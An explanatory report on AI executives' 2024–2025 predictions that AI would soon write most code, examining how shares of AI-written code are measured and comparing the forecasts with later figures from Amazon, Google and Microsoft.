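# AI executives' 2024–2025 predictions that AI would soon write most code

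## The forecasts and what a share of AI-written code measures

Between June 2024 and April 2025, executives at five technology companies predicted that artificial intelligence (AI) would soon write most new code or match a competent human programmer. The companies were Amazon Web Services (Amazon's cloud-computing arm), Meta (the owner of Facebook), OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of the Claude models) and Microsoft. All five were building AI coding tools at the time and employed programmers who used them.

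| Date | Speaker | Company | Claim in brief | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Matt Garman | Amazon Web Services | Most developers may no longer be coding | About June 2026 |
| January 2025 | Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | AI can act as a mid-level engineer | End of 2025 |
| Early 2025 | Kevin Weil and other leaders | OpenAI | AI beats humans at competitive programming | End of 2025 |
| 10 March 2025 | Dario Amodei | Anthropic | AI writes 90% of the code | June to September 2025 |
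| 10 March 2025 | Dario Amodei | Anthropic | AI may write essentially all of the code | March 2026 |
| 31 March 2025 | Kevin Scott | Microsoft | AI generates 95% of code | 2030 |
| 29 April 2025 | Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | AI does perhaps half of the development of Meta's Llama models | April 2026 |
| 29 April 2025 | Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | AI writes most of the code for Llama research | April to October 2026 |

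The deadlines follow the speakers' literal wording and run from the day they spoke. The records of what they said vary in completeness. Full transcripts exist for Amodei, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), and for the last of Zuckerberg's forecasts, in Patel's podcast interview *Mark Zuckerberg — AI will write most Meta code in 18 months*. GeekWire (2025) reported Zuckerberg's "half" forecast, which he made on stage at a Meta conference the same day. Garman spoke privately to employees, and his remark is public only because Business Insider obtained a recording, which Entrepreneur quoted. Scott's forecast comes from a podcast for investors, 20VC's *Microsoft CTO on Where Value Accrues in an AI World* (2025), and its 2030 deadline comes from TechSpot's report.

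### How code gets written and merged

Programmers at a company keep their code in a repository, a shared store that records every change. An engineer who wants to fix a bug or add a feature first works out what the change should do, then edits a separate copy of the files and tests it. When the change works, the engineer opens a pull request, a proposal to add the edited lines to the shared code. Automated tests run on the proposal, and a colleague reads it, often asking for corrections before approving it. The engineer then merges the change into the shared code, and the company deploys it to users later.

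A good deal of code is never merged. Engineers write short scripts to rename files or plot a result, run them once and throw them away. AI's share of merged code can therefore be very different from its share of all code.

In 2024 the main AI tool for programming was code completion, which suggests the next characters or lines as an engineer types. The engineer presses a key to accept the suggestion or keeps typing to ignore it. GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site that hosts much of the world's software, launched Copilot in 2021 as this kind of autocomplete (GitHub, 2025). *AI in software engineering at Google* (Chandra and Tabachnyk, 2024) reported that Google's engineers accepted 37% of the completions that stayed on their screens for more than three-quarters of a second. Engineers also asked chatbots for snippets and pasted the answers into their files. Either way, a human ran the code, saw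 whether it failed and decided what to try next.

A coding agent takes over much of that loop. The engineer gives it a goal, and the agent finds the relevant files, edits them, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again. In June 2024, Chandra and Tabachnyk saw only initial evidence that such automation was feasible, but it was on sale eight months later. GitHub announced an "agent mode" for Copilot on 6 February 2025 (TestingCatalog, 2025). On 24 February, Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code, which Willison (2025), a programmer with a widely read blog, called "extremely powerful" because it could both change code and run the tests on it. The 2021 version of OpenAI's Codex completed lines, and Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Codex Team* describes a 2025 version that finishes whole tasks in the background.

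Garman made his forecast when AI coding tools mainly completed code, while Amodei made his two weeks after the Claude Code preview. Zuckerberg excluded completion from his forecast, telling Patel, "And I don't mean autocomplete." Coding agents kept changing after the forecasts. *November Inflection* (2026) identifies November 2025, when Anthropic released Opus 4.5, as the month when agents became able to solve many harder coding problems.

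### What goes into the percentage

The statement "AI writes 90% of the code" is a measurement only if someone has first settled several questions it leaves open.

The share of code written by AI depends on whose code is counted and how old it is. Amodei spoke of "the code" without saying whose, so he could have meant Anthropic's or that of all professional programmers. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, takes the narrower reading and calls that choice charitable. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, gave a figure at an April 2025 conference for code "inside of our repos", whereas Google's executives quote shares of new code. If a repository of 10 million human-written lines gains a million AI-written lines in a year, AI has written all of the new code but only about 9% of the repository.

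Then there is the denominator, the body of code over which the share is taken. Google's researchers were unusually exact about theirs:

share = accepted AI characters ÷ (typed characters + accepted AI characters)

By this formula, the share was 50% in June 2024, meaning that engineers accepted as many characters from the completion tool as they typed by hand. The formula excludes pasted text, so a function copied from a chatbot or a colleague's file would be counted as neither accepted nor typed. This suited completion, where almost everything happens at the keyboard. The formula also doesn't measure whether the code was later merged.

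Anthropic's own figures differ depending on which code is counted. *When AI builds itself*, the company's 2026 account of AI's role in its work, reports that Claude wrote over 80% of merged lines as of May 2026. According to a footnote, the company's leaders had been saying 90% or more because they included scripts and experimental code. Redwood Research objects to including that code because people who ask how many lines an engineer has written do not usually mean scripts that run once. The objection seems right about ordinary usage, though a researcher who mainly produces experiments might fairly reply that throwaway code is their actual work.

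The unit matters less, but it still affects the measured share. If an engineer types half a line and accepts a completion for the rest, counting characters can split the credit, while counting lines means assigning the whole line to either the engineer or the AI. Lines also vary in substance, and many contain only a bracket. Some companies count larger units. Claude Code's dashboard reports the percentage of pull requests that contain at least one line written with the tool, which could reach 100% even if people wrote most of the lines.

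Attribution, the method of crediting a line to a person or an AI tool, is the least visible of these choices. Anthropic explains its method in the documentation for Claude Code customers. When a pull request is merged, the software extracts the added lines and looks for Claude Code sessions that edited the same files between 21 days before the merge and two days after. It compares the lines with what Claude produced in those sessions, ignoring differences in spacing, quotation marks and capitalization. Claude gets no credit for code that a developer has changed by more than 20%. The count also excludes lines of three characters or fewer and files automatically generated by other software. Anthropic describes the result as a deliberate underestimate.

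Simpler methods miss more AI-written code. In *How We Measured 65% AI-Written Code (And Why Lines Don't Matter)*, Barazany counted commits (saved sets of changes) tagged with Claude as co-author, in a pilot with 30 to 40 engineers. Some of them had worked entirely with Claude Code but committed their changes by hand out of habit, which left no tag, so Barazany concluded that 65% was a minimum. Counts made by outsiders from public data have a similar problem. Amplifying, which tracks agents' activity on GitHub, cannot detect an agent in its count of pull requests if the human user opens the request.

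These errors all lower the measured share, but loose wording can raise it. Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code’s impact with contribution metrics* gives a range of 70–90% for code written "with Claude Code assistance", which is a weaker claim than saying Claude wrote the code. The remaining code is not necessarily human work either, since Anthropic notes that the lines not credited to Claude in its 80% figure include some that other programs generated.

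Finally, a reported share of AI-written code needs to specify whether a human must approve the code. When Google reported in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code, it said engineers reviewed and accepted that code. *The Pulse #113*, an issue of the software industry newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, found the review requirement more interesting than the percentage, because it meant that Google did not trust AI-written code to ship unread. Google attached the same requirement to the much higher share it announced in 2026, according to TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*. A company could in principle drop the review requirement and report the same percentage, but its engineers' work would be very different.

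### Why the same share can mean different things

The share of code written by AI doesn't measure how much code a team produces or how many lines people still write by hand. Suppose one team merges 1,000 lines a week, of which AI writes 900, and another team of the same size merges 8,000, of which AI writes 7,200. Both report 90%, but the second team merges eight times as many lines, and its members still write 800 lines a week by hand, nearly as many as the first team merges in total.

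Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since lines of code measure quantity and not quality. Redwood Research argues that AI makes low-value code very easy to produce, so people produce more of it, which raises the share of code written by AI. An engineer who still writes 1,000 lines a week and has an agent write another 9,000 lines of marginal tooling has reached 90% AI-written code without handing over any of the original work.

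As a second example, suppose an engineer works 40 hours a week and spends 30% of them, or 12 hours, writing code. The rest goes on design, meetings, testing and reading other people's changes. If AI writes 90% of the engineer's code and this takes no human time, the engineer saves 10.8 hours. The same week's work then takes 29.2 hours, so the engineer works about 1.37 times as fast (40 ÷ 29.2), far less than the tenfold gain that "90%" might suggest.

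Checking the AI's output also takes time. If it eats up half of what the engineer saved, the week's work takes 34.6 hours and the speed-up falls to about 1.16. In general, if writing is a fraction *f* of the week, AI does a share *a* of it, and checking takes back a fraction *c* of the time saved, then

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − *f* × *a* × (1 − *c*))

Even if AI wrote every line and nobody checked the code, this engineer would be only 1.43 times as fast, because 28 hours of other work would remain. The part of a process that has not sped up limits the speed of the whole, a principle computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Anthropic, for example, has reported that human review became a bottleneck as the volume of code grew.

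The 30% is an assumption, and the ceiling applies only if AI does nothing but write code. Agents also run tests and look for bugs, which reduces the other 28 hours. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the company's best model as without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. A fourfold gain would require cutting the hours behind each piece of work by three-quarters, and for the engineer in the example, having AI write all the code would not achieve that by itself.

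### Share, ability and jobs

The forecasts in the table are about different things. Amodei and Scott predicted a share of code, as did Zuckerberg in the Patel interview. The "half the development" forecast is harder to classify, because development includes design and testing as well as writing code. Of the others, Garman's is closest to a share, though it concerns how developers spend their time.

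Zuckerberg's January forecast is about a level of ability, that of a "mid-level engineer". The term is loose, but Anthropic's description of how its own staff progress helps illustrate it. Beginners carry out tasks that someone else has specified, such as repairing a broken export button. With experience, they are given a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under load, and must work out the method themselves. OpenAI's forecast is about a narrower ability, competitive programming. Unlike most everyday engineering, it consists of short, precisely stated puzzles with answers that a computer can mark.

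AI can write much of a company's code without being able to do an engineer's job, and the reverse is also possible. In mid-2024, Google's completion tool supplied half the characters in its engineers' code but couldn't do their job. An AI system that could do the job might still write little of a company's code because it cost too much. Zuckerberg said that the AI engineer would be "really expensive to run" at first.

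None of the forecasts in the table includes a number of programmers employed, but much of the press coverage read as if they did. ITPro's *A sign of things to come in software development?* (2025) opened its report on Zuckerberg's forecast of an AI mid-level engineer by suggesting that Meta could begin replacing its human mid-level engineers. Fore (2025), in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, wrote that Amodei's prediction could kill thousands of jobs. The speakers are partly responsible, since Amodei gave the 90% figure in answer to a question about employment. He later complained, in a remark Redwood Research quotes, that people thought the forecast had failed "because we didn't fire 90% of the engineers".

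Whether a rising share of AI-written code reduces the number of programmers depends on how much companies' demand for software grows as it becomes cheaper to make. Amazon cut 14,000 corporate jobs in 2025, yet Fortune (2026) reported in June that the company employed more software developers than two years before.

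## Matt Garman of Amazon Web Services: most developers may not be coding in 24 months

Garman's forecast is the earliest in the table and among the most heavily hedged. He became chief executive of Amazon Web Services (AWS) on 3 June 2024 and made the forecast later that month, in an internal "fireside chat" with employees. Business Insider obtained a recording and reported on it in August. As quoted by Shibu (2024) in *Amazon Cloud CEO Predicts a Future Where Most Software Engineers Don’t Code*, Garman spoke of a time "24 months from now, or some amount of time", added "I can't exactly predict where it is", and said "it's possible that most developers are not coding" by then.

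Garman hedged the date twice and the outcome once. Taken literally, his sentence is almost impossible to refute, because something can be possible and still not happen. Testing it requires dropping the hedges, setting the deadline at June 2026 and asking whether most developers had stopped coding by then. This is stricter than what he claimed, so a near miss should count only lightly against him.

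The headlines mostly dropped the hedges too. The technology news site Futurism ran a headline saying human developers would soon be "a Thing of the Past", although the article, Al-Sibai's *In Leaked Audio, Amazon Cloud CEO Says Human Developers Will Soon Be*, quoted the hedges in full. heise's *AWS boss*, translated from German, had a headline saying programmers "will soon have to change jobs", but described Garman's tone as optimistic. The discussion site Slashdot kept the "could" in its headline, *AWS CEO Says Most Developers Could Stop Coding Soon*. Garman was talking about how developers would spend their day, but the first two headlines were about whether they would still have the job.

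### What Garman meant by coding

"Coding is just kind of like the language that we talk to computers," Garman told the employees. He said the real skill lay in innovating and building something users would find interesting. He meant coding as the step that turns a decision about what software should do into instructions a computer can run. Developers would still have to learn what customers needed and decide what to build, and this would take up more of the job "as opposed to sitting down and actually writing code".

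An AWS spokesperson told Business Insider that the remark was not a warning. According to the statement, which Al-Sibai quotes, Garman had described how AWS would "remove undifferentiated heavy lifting from the developer experience". Amazon has long used "undifferentiated heavy lifting" for work that every company has to do but that gives none an advantage. AWS originally applied the phrase to running servers, and the spokesperson used it for writing code.

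Many programmers who objected to the forecast had a similar picture of the job. One commenter on Slashdot wrote that AI might raise the level of abstraction as compilers once did, but that people would still have to figure out the problem and devise a detailed solution. A compiler is a program that translates code written in a language such as Java into instructions the machine can execute. Programmers stopped writing most of those instructions decades ago, and nobody concluded that they had stopped coding. Whether an engineer who describes a feature to an AI agent in English is "coding" is partly a matter of definition, so the forecast needs at least two readings:

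- Most developers write little code by hand.
- Most developers no longer deal with code at all, even to read or correct it.

Garman's words fit the first reading much better, because he contrasted future work with "actually writing code". Someone who reviews an agent's changes all day isn't writing them.

### Amazon's figures and targets

Amazon's best evidence in 2024 came from upgrading its Java software. Thousands of its applications ran on old versions of Java, and moving one to a newer version means replacing outdated libraries and rewriting whatever no longer works. In August 2024, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, published the results of giving this job to Amazon Q, the company's AI assistant for developers. In the post, which Willison (2024) quoted, Jassy wrote that the average time for an upgrade had fallen from about 50 developer-days to a few hours, saving the equivalent of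 4,500 developer-years. He also wrote that Amazon had upgraded more than half of its production Java systems in under six months, and that developers had shipped 79% of the automatically generated changes unchanged.

The 4,500 years are an estimate of how long the work would have taken by hand. AWS said on its developer blog that it based the estimate on the number of dependencies (outside libraries that an application relies on) it had migrated. At 230 working days a year, 4,500 years would cover about 21,000 upgrades of 50 days each, which is consistent with AWS's statement that it migrated tens of thousands of applications. But AWS spread the saving across "over a thousand developers", or roughly four years of work each. Amazon is unlikely to have put them on Java upgrades for that long, so without the tool it would probably have left many applications on old versions for longer. The $260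 million a year that AWS also reported came from the upgraded software running more efficiently, not from savings in developers' pay.

The upgrades do show AI taking over coding in Garman's sense, since nobody had to decide what to build. They were also unusually easy to hand over, because each application already worked and engineers could compare its behavior before and after. The same assistant did much worse on ordinary programming, and six months into Garman's 24-month forecast, his prediction did not describe how AWS itself worked. Del Rey (2024) spoke to a dozen current and former AWS employees late that year for *Matt Garman rose from intern to AWS CEO*. One manager said the tool's answers could be "comically incorrect at times". Another said it referred to libraries that didn't exist and called it "unusable", though one of the two had seen it improve over the previous month or two.

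Later figures mostly count people who use AI, so they give little indication of how much code it writes. In August 2025 Garman said that 80% of AWS developers used AI in some part of their work, such as building unit tests or writing documentation, according to The Stack, a technology news site. That 80% would include a developer who asks for one unit test a week and writes everything else by hand. In the same interview he called boasting about the number of AI-generated lines a "silly metric". His objection is fair, but it leaves outsiders without the most direct test of his forecast.

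Amazon also pushed its engineers to use the tools. TelecomLive's *Amazon wants 80% of its developers to use AI for coding* cites a Financial Times report that the company set a target for 80% of developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. Amazon wanted them to use Kiro, the coding tool it had launched in July 2025 and was selling to customers. In a November 2025 memo, it told engineers that it did not plan to support additional AI development tools from other firms, according to Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025). Some engineers resented the limits on Claude Code, and in 2026 Amazon relented and allowed both it and OpenAI's Codex. Futurism's *Kiro Dreams of AI Sushi* reports that Amazon responded that its teams were still "primarily using" Kiro.

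The pressure made the usage numbers less reliable. Amazon had set up internal leaderboards of AI use, and some employees ran pointless tasks on an agent platform called Meshclaw to raise their scores. In Platformer's *The CEO of AWS on why Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns*, an interview with the technology journalist Casey Newton, Garman said Amazon had chosen the wrong measure and quickly replaced it. Amazon's senior engineers went further in an October 2026 memo to all its software developers, which Terkowitz (2026) published in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*. They call counts of tokens (the units of text that AI models process), tool adoption and code changes "deeply flawed", but say these counts have correlated well with results so far.

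### June 2026

In the month the forecast came due, Newton asked Garman how close Amazon was to meeting it. "Close," Garman replied. "I think we probably didn't exactly hit it, but we're directionally on that path." He recalled that two years earlier, one of the best skills a developer could have was writing a good line of Java and fixing it when it failed to compile. He said most of Amazon's developers no longer did that, though people still wrote most of certain kinds of code.

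Garman's answer conceded a miss, but if most developers at Amazon no longer wrote code by hand, the forecast had come true on the first reading. He seems to have had a tougher standard in mind. He went on to describe a company in which every developer directs several agents, and agents also do the testing and patching, and said Amazon was "not 100% there yet".

Garman sells coding agents, so he has a reason to exaggerate how much his own engineers use them, and he gave no count. Later evidence from inside Amazon partly supports him. Marc Brooker, a vice president and distinguished engineer at AWS, opened the company's annual conference on 30 November 2026 with figures from his own career, according to *AWS连甩AI开发新品* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西. Brooker wrote about 77,000 lines of code in 2016. In 2026, the projects he worked on with coding agents produced more than 300,000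 lines, though that total may include colleagues' work.

Brooker also compared developers in Amazon's retail business. Those who added AI tools but largely kept their old habits became 10–30% more productive, which is about what one would expect if AI sped up only the writing of code, as in the earlier worked example. Teams that reorganized their work around agents released code four times as often at the median, and dozens of teams released it at least ten times as often as in 2025. Release frequency is an imprecise measure of output, since a team can release the same work in smaller pieces, and the teams that chose to reorganize may have had the most to gain.

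The size of each group matters a good deal for Garman's forecast, but 智东西 does not report it. The October memo suggests that the first group was not small. Four months after the deadline, the memo urged engineers who had not yet brought AI into their daily work to do so "as soon as possible", and said that the change was still at an early stage.

The team that builds Kiro is at the other extreme. In *One engineer, 50 agents*, Doerrfeld (2026) interviewed its head of engineering, Kathy Kam, who said that one engineer there might have as many as 50 agents running at once. The agents plan, write and review changes and open the pull requests. "Agents can produce code," Kam said, and her engineers now spend their effort organizing that production. A team that builds a coding agent will naturally be ahead of the rest of the company in using such agents.

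On the first reading, the forecast was probably true of Amazon's own developers at or soon after the deadline, though this rests mainly on Garman's word. He was speaking to AWS staff but said "most developers", and industry-wide surveys are better evidence for programmers elsewhere.

On the second reading the forecast was false, for reasons Garman gave himself. He told Newton that developers still had to understand how software works and how systems fit together, and that nobody at Amazon could tell an AI to "go write S3", the company's vast storage service, and get S3 back. "I can't imagine when that happens," he said. Engineers also remain responsible for whatever they ship, according to 智东西's account of the working principles AWS presented at the conference. The same principles recommend giving agents tasks that take an hour or two without human help and treating code as disposable, which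 suggests engineers will have less contact with code.

Garman was less accurate about what would fill the time. In 2024 he expected developers to turn to customers and products. By 2026 he said that some AI-heavy teams spent the smallest part of their time on coding and more on the product, but they also spent more time "babysitting deployments", because the systems that release software to users hadn't kept up. The fastest retail teams slowed down for the first month or two, or longer, while they restructured their code, wrote down background for the agents and built tests the agents could run themselves. Kam said that without careful planning, an agent produces code that suits its own task but is "not great for everyone else", so engineers have to divide the work in advance and write conventions for the agents to follow. Her team also takes more care over decisions that are hard to undo,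 such as how Kiro's memory works, than over add-ons it can easily withdraw. All this is engineering work, and much of it requires close knowledge of the code.

### Replacing junior developers

In August 2025, Garman told the AI podcaster Matthew Berman that he had met business leaders who thought AI could replace all their junior staff. He recalled answering, "That's the dumbest thing I've ever heard" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He argued that junior employees cost the least and take most readily to AI tools, and that a company that stops hiring them will have nobody in ten years who has learned anything. ITPro's *AWS CEO Matt Garman just said what everyone is thinking about AI* presented this as a blunt message to companies considering replacing junior staff with AI. Rogelberg (2025) reported in *AWS CEO says replacing young employees with AI* that Garman repeated the point to WIRED that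 December.

This contradicts the headline about developers becoming a thing of the past, but not what Garman said in 2024, which was about developers' tasks. The Stack reports that in the Berman interview he said both that the world would need more software developers and that they would break problems down, have agents write the code and review the result instead of writing Java themselves.

Garman's defense of junior staff follows partly from his forecast. If fluency in a programming language matters less, a new graduate's lack of it matters less too, and Garman told Newton that Amazon had started to look for the ability to learn more than for existing skills. But beginners have traditionally learned how software works by writing small, well-specified pieces of it, which is the work that agents took over first. Garman's ten-year argument explains why a company should want junior developers,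 but not how they will acquire the understanding he says they still need if they rarely write code. He is also counting on demand for software to keep growing, which he didn't mention in his 2024 remark.

Amazon planned to take on 11,000 interns and recent graduates in 2026, according to *‘Wipe out and change are different’* (Fore, 2026), though that figure covers more than programmers and many internships are temporary. Amazon also cut roughly 30,000 corporate jobs between October 2025 and June 2026, according to Platformer. Jassy said the first round of cuts was "not even really AI-driven, not right now at least", but he had written in June 2025 that AI would shrink the corporate workforce.

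Other employers may not take Garman's advice. Shibu (2025) noted that Meta and Microsoft had slowed their hiring of recent graduates. Rogelberg cited an August 2025 Stanford University study that found AI was already disproportionately affecting entry-level workers, particularly software engineers and customer service agents aged 22 to 25.

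## Google and Microsoft: reported shares of AI-written code and a forecast of 95% by 2030

Google has announced a company-wide share of AI-written code several times since October 2024. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, made none of the forecasts in the table, but his figures show how quickly AI-written code spread inside one very large employer of programmers. Microsoft has given fewer figures. Its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, predicted in March 2025 that AI would generate 95% of code by 2030, and four weeks later Nadella put the current share at 20–30%.

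### Google's figures from 2024 to 2026

Pichai gave his first figure on a call with investors on 29 October 2024, saying that AI generated "more than a quarter of all new code at Google" and that this code was "reviewed and accepted by engineers", according to Silicon Republic's *A quarter of Google code now generated using AI*. He offered the figure as a sign of a tangible productivity gain. McKenna (2024), writing in Fortune, noted that some critics were accusing technology companies of using investor calls to praise their AI spending without showing such gains.

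On the equivalent call in April 2025, Pichai said the share was "well over 30%". This time he described it slightly differently, as checked-in code (Google's term for merged code) for which people had accepted AI-suggested solutions. On 22 April 2026, he said the share had risen from 50% the previous autumn to 75%, again subject to engineers' approval. Google does not seem to have updated the number since. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) still gave the 75% figure on 21 October.

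The table sets Pichai's figures beside two earlier ones from Google's researchers.

| Date | Share | What the figure covered | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2.6% | Code added by a completion tool | Google's researchers |
| June 2024 | 50% | Characters typed or accepted from completion | Google's researchers |
| October 2024 | More than 25% | All new code | Pichai |
| April 2025 | Well over 30% | Checked-in code | Pichai |
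| Autumn 2025 | 50% | New code | Pichai |
| April 2026 | 75% | New code | Pichai |

The share of AI-written code that Pichai reported for Google tripled in 18 months. This could mean that engineers wrote as many lines by hand as before while Google's total output of new code tripled, or that total output stayed the same while they wrote only a third as many lines by hand. The shares alone don't show which happened.

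### Why the researchers' 50% came before Pichai's 25%

Google's engineers can't have halved their use of AI between June and October 2024, so Pichai and the researchers must have been measuring different things. The researchers' formula, given earlier, leaves out pasted text. A count of all new code would presumably include pasted text, along with files that other programs generate, and so would produce a lower share:

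share of all new code = accepted AI characters ÷ (typed + accepted + all other new characters)

Suppose engineers type 50 characters and accept 50 suggested by AI. The share is 50% by the researchers' formula. It would fall to 25% only if the total also included 100 characters of pasted or machine-generated text, as many as the typed and accepted characters combined. That is a lot, but perhaps possible at a company that automates as much as Google does.

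Other differences could account for part of the gap. An engineer may accept a suggestion and delete it a minute later, in which case it counts in a log of editor activity but not in a count of merged code. Pichai's figures may also use a larger unit than characters. Chandra and Tabachnyk reported that a separate AI feature, which adapts pasted code to its new surroundings, was responsible for about 2% of code in the editor, and that AI helped resolve more than 8% of reviewers' comments on code. If Pichai's "generated by AI" included these features, his figure should have been a little higher than one based on completion alone, so any explanation of the gap would have to outweigh that increase.

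Google's figures show how much the share of AI-written code can depend on the design of the tool. Google Research's *ML-Enhanced Code Completion Improves Developer Productivity*, from 2022, covered more than 10,000 of the company's developers. They accepted 25% of the suggestions that stayed on screen long enough to count, at an average of 21 characters each, and machine learning added 2.6% of all code. By June 2024 the acceptance rate had risen by about half, to 37%. If the 2022 and 2024 shares of code are comparable, the number of accepted characters for each typed character rose about 37-fold over the same period, so most of that growth must have come from more frequent or longer suggestions, or from the tool reaching more engineers.

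Chandra and Tabachnyk credit larger models, better selection of the surrounding code that the model sees, and training on records of which suggestions engineers had accepted, rejected or corrected. They say their team sets targets for the acceptance rate because engineers spend time reading each suggestion. A lower target would let the tool show more doubtful suggestions. Engineers would probably accept a few more characters but waste more time reading suggestions they reject, so the share of AI-written code could rise while the tool became less useful.

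The 2024 formula would not work for coding agents, which edit files directly, so that nobody types the characters or accepts them one suggestion at a time. Pichai said in April 2026 that Google was moving to "agentic workflows", in which AI systems act with increasing autonomy, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. His 75% figure must therefore come from a method that can count code written by agents. The figures are a fair guide to growth if Google used the same method in 2024, but if it changed methods as agents spread, the change could account for some of the rise from 25% to 75%. It is not clear from Pichai's public statements which happened.

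Comparisons between companies are weaker still. Google's 75% looks close to the 80% that Anthropic reported soon afterwards. Anthropic's share had been less than 5% before the Claude Code preview, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. But the two companies may credit lines to AI differently, for example when an engineer edits them afterwards, so either company could be ahead. It is still hard to doubt that Google's share rose, because a change in counting would have to be very large to produce a threefold rise by itself, and other companies' agents were improving quickly over the same months.

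Engineers' approval can also involve very different amounts of work. Approving a completion can take a single keypress for half a line, while approving an agent's work may mean reading a change that spans dozens of files, none of which the engineer wrote. Google requires a colleague to approve human-written changes too, so requiring review of AI-written code is not by itself a sign of special distrust. The Pragmatic Engineer did see it as a sign of distrust, and noted that Google already had extensive automated testing and released changes gradually. As the share of AI-written code and the volume of code rise, the review requirement gives engineers more to read that nobody on their team has thought through line by line.

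### How much faster Google's engineers work

Pichai has treated the share of AI-written code as the less important number. In June 2025, he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the most important measure was how much AI had increased the speed at which Google's engineers work, and that the company estimated the increase at 10%.

A gain of 10% is compatible with AI writing more than 30% of the code. In the earlier worked example, an engineer spends 30% of the week writing code. If AI writes 30% of that code and nobody needs time to check it, the formula gives a speed-up of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.3 × 0.3), or about 1.10. The match is partly luck, because the 30% of the week was an assumption. If checking took up half the time saved, the gain would be only about 5%, and the rest of Google's gain would have to come from elsewhere, such as AI that answers questions about unfamiliar code. On the same assumptions,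 the 75% share of April 2026 would imply a gain of between 13% and 29%, depending on whether checking took up half the time saved or none of it.

Google's data also show that speed need not rise in proportion to the share of AI-written code. In the 2022 trial, developers with the completion tool spent 6% less time on each coding iteration, the interval between one build or test and the next, although the tool added only 2.6% of the code. A suggestion may save an engineer from looking up a function's name as well as typing it. According to a statement by Pichai reported by The Decoder, agents and engineers at Google worked together to complete one complex code migration six times faster than would have been possible a year earlier. Migrations, which also went well at Amazon, involve editing many lines. If Google counts those lines as new code, a few big migrations can raise its share considerably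 without changing most engineers' daily work.

The share of code written by AI leaves out much of what engineers use AI for. In the third quarter of 2025, around the time Google's share reached half, researchers analyzed 1,110 written comments from the company's software engineers on how AI tools had affected their work over the previous three months. *Balancing AI tensions*, from Google's DORA research program on software delivery, reports that most of the comments concerned generating code, looking for information, reviewing code or testing it. Of these activities, only generating code adds directly to the share. If an engineer spends an hour tracing a fault with a chatbot and then types a two-line fix, the count records two human-written lines.

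Google has also included AI goals in performance reviews. Like Amazon's leaderboards, this gives engineers a reason to use the tools even when a task doesn't call for them. An engineer who could rename a variable by hand in a few seconds may ask an agent to do it instead, which raises the share of AI-written code without increasing output. Nobody outside Google can tell how common this is, but the possibility is a reason to treat speed, reliability and finished projects as better evidence of AI's usefulness than the percentage of code it writes.

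### What people still did at Google DeepMind

In October 2026, as part of a safety assessment of its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind examined whether AI was speeding up AI research. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. AI was automating some components of the work, but humans remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

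These figures are compatible because the share of AI-written code measures how much of the code AI wrote, while the 88% measures how often an engineer had to help. If a team makes 100 changes and AI writes 90% of the lines in each one, the share of AI-written code is 90%, even if an engineer had to redirect the agent or write part of the solution in 88 of those changes.

The 88% figure is ambiguous too. "Steer" could mean a single sentence of correction or an afternoon spent working out why an agent's design would fail, so the figure doesn't measure how much human time the changes took. It also counts changes rather than lines, so a one-line update to a setting has the same weight as a new system. The changes that needed no human steering may have been mostly small and routine. The figure is still more informative about the forecasts than another share of lines would be, because several of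 the executives predicted how much of an engineer's work AI would do.

DeepMind found no significant acceleration, which suggests that AI-written code does not necessarily mean faster progress. According to Decrypt, the laboratory's internal index of model capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and DeepMind attributed Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organizational investment. Researchers still have to choose experiments, wait for training runs and interpret the results. Faster coding helps with those tasks only indirectly, which limits the overall speedup, as Amdahl's law would suggest.

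The laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was more enthusiastic a few weeks later. In an interview published on 29 November 2026, he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). His claim is in tension with the October report but does not contradict it outright, because AI could be doing much of the work needed to keep progress on its earlier path, and the laboratory had released further Gemini 4 models since the assessment. The report deserves more weight on whether progress had accelerated by October, because it rests on measurements, but it can't rule out a change of pace in November.

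### Nadella's 20–30%

Microsoft's best-known figure is much less definite than Google's. On 29 April 2025, Nadella said that "maybe 20%, 30%" of the code in Microsoft's repositories "and some of our projects are probably all written by software". He was on stage with Zuckerberg, who made his "half the development" forecast in the same conversation.

The second half of Nadella's statement can be read in two ways. TechSpot reported that AI had written 20–30% of the code in some projects, which would mean the estimate didn't cover all of Microsoft's code. Nadella may instead have meant that the percentage applied to the repositories in general and that software had written all of the code in a few projects. "Written by software" is also broader than "written by AI", since programmers have used ordinary programs to generate routine code for decades.

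Nadella more likely meant 20–30% of new code, or of the code in projects where AI tools were in heavy use, than 20–30% of everything in Microsoft's repositories. Copilot launched in 2021, so nearly all the AI-written code in the repositories would have been less than four years old. Even if AI wrote a third of the code Microsoft added in those years, which is generous for 2021 and 2022, code from those years would have to make up 60% of the repositories for AI's share to reach 20%. That is hard to believe of a company that maintains products such as Windows and Office, whose code goes back decades.

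In tianpan.co's *Microsoft CEO*, a forum post, a manager of more than 40 engineers at a large financial company said there is no reliable, standard way to measure the percentage of a repository written by AI. Nadella's "maybe" and "probably" suggest that he was giving an impression rather than a measurement. This makes his figure a weak starting point for calculating later growth in Microsoft's AI-written share.

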